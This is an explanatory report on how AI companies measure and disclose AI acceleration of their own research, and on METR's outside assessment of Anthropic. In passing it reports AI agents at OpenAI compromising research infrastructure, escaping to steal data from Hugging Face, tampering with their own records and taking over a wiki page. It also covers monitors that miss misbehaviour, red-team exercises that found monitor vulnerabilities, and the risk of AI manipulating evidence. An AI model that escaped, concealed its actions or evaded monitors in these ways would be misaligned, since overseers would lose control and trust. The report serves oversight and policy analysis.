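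Reviewers cannot estimate the missing rate from the 50 transcripts they read, because the system selects transcripts that look suspicious. They would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If they read 3,000 of these and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained misbehaviour. Among 50 million transcripts, up to 50,000 could still contain it.

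### OpenAI

OpenAI published figures on its use of agents in *Research acceleration*, the 6 September 2026 post that announced its research intern. It reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the organisation's people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and notes that the count includes agents started by other agents. A researcher who leaves three agents running from nine to five adds three agent-workdays, whether the agents solve the problem or repeat a failed fix all day. The figure therefore measures how much researchers use agents, not how much research the agents complete. OpenAI has since repeated it in *The work now within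 reach*, an essay about what its products can do for businesses.

The company also reported what this use would cost at the rates outside customers pay. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, uses more than $600 worth a day, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the daily figure is more than $7,000. These figures count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

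OpenAI's data on whether agents succeed come closer to measuring progress. The company used an AI classifier to sort tasks by how long a person would need for them and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions with unclear outcomes. If harder tasks more often end unclearly, this would inflate the success rates.

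Some of the evidence is indirect. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. They post fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

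The post also gives a rare account of a company restricting its own research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to deploy.

On 7 August, OpenAI confined the model Astra to more secure environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers mostly moved to other models. The computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed dropped by only about 2%.

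OpenAI believes that companies, including itself, should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). It plans to keep reporting even without such a rule, within the limits of security and trade secrets, but it did not set a date for the next report. It also wrote that the benefits of automated research do not make rapid RSI a goal worth pursuing in itself.

When reporting is voluntary, companies choose what to report. According to Fortune, evidence emerged just before the post appeared that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. This was a different group from the one behind the July escape.

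### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind covers research automation in its model safety reports. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed machine-learning research among four areas where severe risks might arise. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, devotes about five pages to research automation. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning the research process as a whole. It also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

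The report's sections on weapons, hacking and manipulation each have a part on independent outside testing, but its assessment of research automation does not.

On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October finding. In an interview, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities and faster launches (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own and said that people would keep overseeing it.

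The two statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu was using RSI loosely, to mean AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. The October report also found that parts of this work were becoming automated. Faster debugging can bring a launch forward without speeding up the research that determines how capable the next generation will be. The four releases in five weeks may also be variants of one advance, and conditions may have changed between October and late November.

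But if self-improvement was a major cause of the gains in capability, it is hard to see how its effect on research could be insignificant. The two statements also had different audiences. Reporting no acceleration in a safety report weakens the case for new precautions, whereas describing rapid progress in a newspaper interview helps promote the models. An estimate of how long the same advances would have taken without AI would help show whether the statements conflict.

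### Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

Meta's internal target for the last quarter of 2025 was for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The target does not show how much agents assisted or separate AI research from other programming.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, publishes model cards, short documents on how it tested a model. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI (2025) listed tests of the potential for abuse, of worrying tendencies such as deception, and of knowledge that could be used for both peaceful and harmful ends, but not of the ability to automate AI research. The card dates from September 2025, and the company may have widened its tests since. Elon Musk addressed the subject more directly in March 2026, when he said that people were less and less in the loop, but he gave no data.

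Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures also describe only their own research, so they are of limited use for judging the pace of the whole field. They don't show how far automation has gone at Chinese developers such as Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. Anthropic argues that a meaningful slowdown would have to include leading developers in several countries, each able to check on the others.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

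The share of code that AI writes is hard to compare across companies because they measure it differently. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024. This is close to Anthropic's 80%, but Google's figure covers the whole company, including teams that don't work on AI models. Anthropic counts lines that enter its production codebase. Meta's target counts code changes in which an agent helped, so a change could qualify even if a person wrote most of it.

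Anthropic and OpenAI both used Epoch AI's work on research tasks, but their results measure different things. Anthropic used the automation levels to rate how much of each task Claude does. OpenAI used the task categories to sort the text its agents produce, which shows what agents work on but not how much people still do. An agent that writes thousands of lines of test code adds a lot to OpenAI's count, but the same task might stay at AL3 in Anthropic's index if an engineer directs every step.

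The figures also come from different dates. Anthropic's code figure is from May 2026, its compute figure is from one week in July, and OpenAI's agent-workdays figure is from mid-August. These gaps matter because the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A company that reports two months after a competitor may appear to be ahead only because its data are newer.

None of these numbers can be converted into a speed-up of research either. That would require an estimate of how long the same advances would have taken without AI, which agent-hours and lines of code don't provide. Google DeepMind did judge overall speed, but other companies may use its term, "significant", differently. The accuracy of the published figures is a separate question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to examine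 the pace of research at that company.

| Company | What outsiders can see | How often | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Essay with internal data | Once, in June 2026 | Share of merged code, code per engineer, staff estimates, tests of models | How much faster research as a whole has become |
| Anthropic | Measurements of AI development | Regularly, from September 2026 | Share of work at each automation level, oversight of agents, division of computing power | How often the monitors miss misbehaviour |
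| Anthropic | Risk report with a section on automated research | August 2026 edition | Written assessment of risk | Redacted passages |
| OpenAI | Post on research acceleration | September 2026, with more to follow at no set date | Agent running time, spending, experiments, task success | What the agents' running time achieves; the share of computing power for safety |
| Google DeepMind | Safety reports on models | With model releases, including November 2025 and October 2026 | Written judgement on the acceleration of research | A part on outside testing of research automation |
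| Meta | Internal targets that reached the press | No schedule | Share of code changes with help from agents | Results, and any separate figure for AI research |
| SpaceXAI | Model card for Grok 4 Fast; remarks by Musk | Card in September 2025, remarks in March 2026 | Tests for abuse, worrying tendencies and dual-use knowledge | Tests or data on research automation |

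## What have outsiders been able to check?

AI companies measured most of these figures themselves, and outsiders need the underlying data to check them. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit, what METR called "unprecedented access" to data on its research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the basis for its conclusion.

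### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR saw staff surveys. For models that Anthropic never released, METR learned the date when most employees gained access, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones.

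*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. The team worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable, so METR did not verify the company's figure of 6% for safety research.

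METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### How METR estimated the pace

A single benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, cannot track progress for long. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a bad model and a very bad one both score 0%, and a good model and a much better one both score 100%. The benchmark can distinguish models only while their scores lie in between, and rapid progress makes that period short.

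The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test. Suppose models A and B have both taken an easy test, and models B and C a hard one. B's results show how much harder the second test is, so A can be compared with C. Anthropic's in-house version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method.

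To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one for an earlier period and one for a later period, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's models had thus made nearly two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Other ways of analysing the data gave different answers:

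| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also draws on redacted evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

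The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternatives give different results largely because they make different assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are. If a model's score rises from 90% to 95%, the size of the advance depends on how much harder the newly solved questions are than the rest. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone are not enough to distinguish a slight acceleration from a near-tripling.

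METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep and weaken the finding about Anthropic. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would leave the finding largely intact.

A one-time jump could also look like an acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was such a jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Recent unreleased models make this less plausible because they continue the steeper trend, and they also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could still have exaggerated the contrast.

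Most of the METR team settled on a doubling for "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) summarised this more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how scores on such tasks relate to wider real-world ability.

The measuring problem is getting worse. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly all of the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked separately at public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and also concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Outsiders who rely on old tests could miss an acceleration as it happens.

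### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. That share would mean AI raised the pace by about 80% if the pace has doubled, but by only about 24% if the pace is actually 1.3 times the old one.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change was due to AI. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

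Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. The objection turns on the difference between the computing power that trains a finished model and the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to:

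labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would multiply progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is less than half the increase from doubling both. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic's published breakdown of its computing power covers a single week in July, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the amount used for experiments grew.

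Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction and asks how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four while computing power still supplies one, software has to supply three, which is triple its earlier pace.

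Better software requires computing power to test ideas as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup. Cotra allows for a software speedup of two to three times, which requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase might be about tenfold.

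That is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls. They voted with emoji, and their average answer was a roughly twelvefold speedup from the company's best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and matching a rough calculation does not strengthen them much. Cotra also assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. If Tadepalli is right that it grew faster, the same doubling would have needed less help from AI.

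The cause of the speedup also matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the view that computing power limits research. Davidson still thinks such limits could appear later. But if Anthropic did give researchers much more computing power, the doubling is weaker evidence against that view.

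None of this is recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could soon, and Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What the redactions leave for readers

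Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used a table to list the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

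Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The concern about helping other companies is reasonable if a faster race is dangerous. But it only explains withholding the details from the public, not from an independent body with secure facilities.

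Readers can still test part of the case. METR published a chart of index scores that includes unreleased models under neutral labels such as "Model 4". In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw the chart in several ways, for example without trend lines or with only the largest models. One version that fitted quite well had a jump at Mythos, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. So a reader with only the public data can find an acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

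Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders cannot examine the 80% figure the way dprkay examined the chart.

Mowshowitz reads the assessment as a hint that the redacted evidence supports a stronger case than the public evidence does. METR was more guarded, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding it.

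### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed the sections on automated research in Anthropic's risk reports. The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion in a review published in May, but found that the report did not adequately support it.

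Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little information about the overall risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. More broadly, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

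Anthropic had not properly established its conclusion when it wrote the report, and METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Evidence that emerged after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 persuaded METR, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second review to cover the planned changes. It advised readers to use the first review, which covered the report as METR originally received it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also asked for better surveys and for indicators that would give earlier warning. The automation index that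 Anthropic began publishing in September is closer to what METR had asked for.

The dispute over the August report was about wording. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also conceded there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

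A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but 2 was also the level at which Anthropic's safety framework called for a response. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in the same week as METR's review that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

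METR has worked under different terms in different engagements. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report, on models that might act against people's intentions.

| METR's work | Evidence available | Anthropic's control over the text |
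|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

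Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept their conclusions. But they had seen little beyond the risk report, so Anthropic had less to keep confidential. Anthropic removed the most from public view in the engagement that gave METR the most evidence.

### Staff surveys

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be badly wrong, as METR showed in 2025. In its trial, experienced open-source developers completed tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They were 19% slower with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

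The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, and METR tried to repeat it with newer ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were too unreliable to measure the effect. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who benefited most from AI were probably among them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task took.

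Some commentators nevertheless cited the new study as proof of an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026) corrected them in *METR's developer productivity research*. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The first trial is still a useful warning about self-reports, although it doesn't show how well today's agents work.

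Survey questions can also confuse speed with value. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour is working six times faster, but the gain in value is much smaller if the chart was never worth an hour's work. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about the two separately. METR considers surveys flawed but useful, since they are cheap and can address questions that researchers couldn't otherwise study.

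The same problems affect Anthropic's March 2026 survey, in which the median respondent reported about four times as much output. Redwood Research asked the company to publish the question and say how long respondents spent answering it. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether "four times" refers to speed, value or a general impression.

### Lines of code

Code counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they need much interpretation. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person would raise research output. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that each line is as useful as before, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

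Kwa found that the estimate stayed near 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. Researchers shift their time to the other work if code can't replace it, and spend more time coding if it can.

It is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for comparable tasks, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. They may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value. The table applies these corrections to the same simple model. The last column uses the formula Tadepalli adopts, with computing power unchanged.

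| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Increase in a researcher's output | Increase in the pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code has little value | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

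The eightfold increase could therefore mean that software progress sped up by 80% or by 30%. Kwa's central estimate was that a researcher's output had risen to about 2.5 times its earlier level, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. The figures also leave out any help from AI with tasks other than coding, which would raise them. Anthropic could narrow the range by having someone compare samples of old and new code for length and usefulness.

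### The Hugging Face incident

Outside checks can also follow an accident, such as the July 2026 escape at OpenAI, in which agents stole data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 28 July, METR set out the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such an event should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share the results, according to METR's *Updates*.

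METR also conducted what it called a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. On 30 September, about ten weeks after the incident, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate an account of it from outside OpenAI. His written testimony also covered similar risks across the industry.

An investigation after the fact depends on the records the company's systems kept. In this case, the agents had tried to tamper with their records. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

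Outsiders have also tested the companies' monitors directly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such a test can prove that a monitor has gaps, but not how often real misbehaviour goes undetected because of them.

A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. They tested the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, around the time of the escape. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

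## What have companies promised to do when AI speeds up their research?

METR could study Anthropic's research only because Anthropic agreed to it. The companies have made more lasting promises in their safety frameworks. In these published policies, they name the capabilities they consider dangerous and commit to a response. Some laws now require large developers to publish such a policy, but each company writes its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research automation, and Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold.

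### How a safety framework works

A framework sets a threshold, a way to test whether a model has reached it, and what the company must do if it has. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models for this ability. If a model may have it, the company filters the model's answers, pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

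Research automation fits this scheme less well. A tester can question a single model about weapons, but faster research shows up across a whole company over many months, after the models responsible have already done the work.

### Thresholds at three companies

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is full substitution, meaning that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost.

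The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. The earlier rate is the higher of two figures: the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Recovering from a slow period would therefore not be enough to qualify.

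In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, because training runs use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient. At double the rate, the gain in one year is 81-fold (9 × 9).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set two levels.

| Framework | Threshold | Who decides | What must follow | What the public learns |
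|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security projects, central records of AI development, alignment tests, outside review | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group | Stronger security | Test results and reasoning, with major releases |
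| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | As for "High" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As for "High" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Safety reports on models; the company aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
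| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | As for acceleration | As for acceleration, with stricter security | As for acceleration |

A company that doubled its pace of progress could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's "Critical" level, which requires a fivefold speedup or a superhuman research agent. OpenAI's promise is thus stricter, but it applies to a much more distant event. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so outsiders cannot tell how much its research could have sped up before October 2026 while it still reported no significant acceleration.

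All three companies decide for themselves whether they have met a threshold. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues find that senior staff and safety committees still make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop. They use "handoff" to mean delegating work to AI agents in steps, starting with research, then its review, and finally these decisions, which they expect companies may soon begin to delegate. Even before then, agents may produce much of the evidence people use to decide. Anthropic's policy includes a warning that, at its threshold, analysts should consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence.

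### How the definitions have changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for research automation. But the company did commit to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In October 2024, it tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. The same revision loosened the policy on models that could copy themselves and operate independently. That ability had been a trigger for stronger safeguards, but now prompted only further tests and preparation.

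In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels. The lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. If a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower, entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on subjective judgements. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and replaced the entry-level threshold with one set at the work of large, top-tier research teams. A separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covered the risk of sabotage.

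The rewrite also dropped the pledge to pause. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It also introduced regular Risk Reports, public safety goals with target dates, and outside review of some reports.

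Two further changes concerned the meaning of "double". In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. This was a fair clarification, since the February text already described compressing two years of progress into one. But it mattered because staff had estimated in March that AI quadrupled their output, so Anthropic might already have met the threshold if "double" had referred to productivity.

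The July 2026 revision narrowed the definition so that the threshold applies only if overall progress accelerates. For example, ideas might become harder to find, so that progress would fall to half its old speed without AI but stays the same with it. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the threshold would not apply. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement (RSI). The company would still depend heavily on AI for its research in that case, and people could still lose track of how the work was done.

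Google DeepMind also narrowed its definition. Its 2024 framework covered models that could significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. By September 2025, the acceleration level applied only if AI had already been used to accelerate research and progress had sped up. OpenAI mostly clarified its position. In 2023 it treated self-improvement as part of a broader category, model autonomy, and in 2025 it gave self-improvement its own category and a numerical test.

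### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

Anthropic disclosed in a document for investors that it had met its threshold. The document, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is part of the paperwork for the company's first public sale of shares. Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Companies that sell shares in the United States must describe the risks to their business, and they can be liable for misleading statements. According to its cover, no regulator had checked the document's accuracy.

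In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

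A day before the filing, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. This conclusion is compatible with the statement in the filing, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

Anthropic relied on expectations because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. If a model starts to speed up research in January, the better models that result may not finish training until summer, and several must appear before a benchmark trend visibly changes. A company that waited for that change would take precautions months too late.

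Even so, the decision may have come late. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had called this plausible for the July models, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence that METR could not discuss. Anthropic stated its conclusion in the filing, but it has not disclosed which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

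### What the threshold required

The policy lists five things that Anthropic will do after meeting the threshold, but meeting it did not oblige the company to pause. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, shows how far the company believed it had got with most of the five by 19 October 2026.

| Duty | Status | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security projects | "Broadly achieved", after Anthropic moved one deadline from May to September; little work on physical security | Anthropic's summary |
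| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and misconduct by people or AI | Target date of 1 January 2027 | Anthropic's later account of whether it met the goal |
| Systematic assessments of how models behave | Assessments continue, but Anthropic retired the related goal | Results published with new models |
| Internal testers who find more ways round safeguards than outside bounty hunters | Completed early | Anthropic's summary; it plans a longer post |
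| Risk Report with outside review | Next report due by February 2027 | The redacted report and the reviewer's comments |

The most specific evidence is on internal testing, where an automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. All the comparisons concerned biological weapons, so they do not show how well the system tests other safeguards.

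The central records are the most relevant to a loss of control, because they are meant to reveal sabotage by AI agents inside the company. Anthropic declared the threshold met seven weeks before its target date for these records. It had expected to finish most of its goals by the time its models could dramatically accelerate research, and it considered that acceleration plausible as early as 2027. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the document that sets out how Claude should behave, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed.

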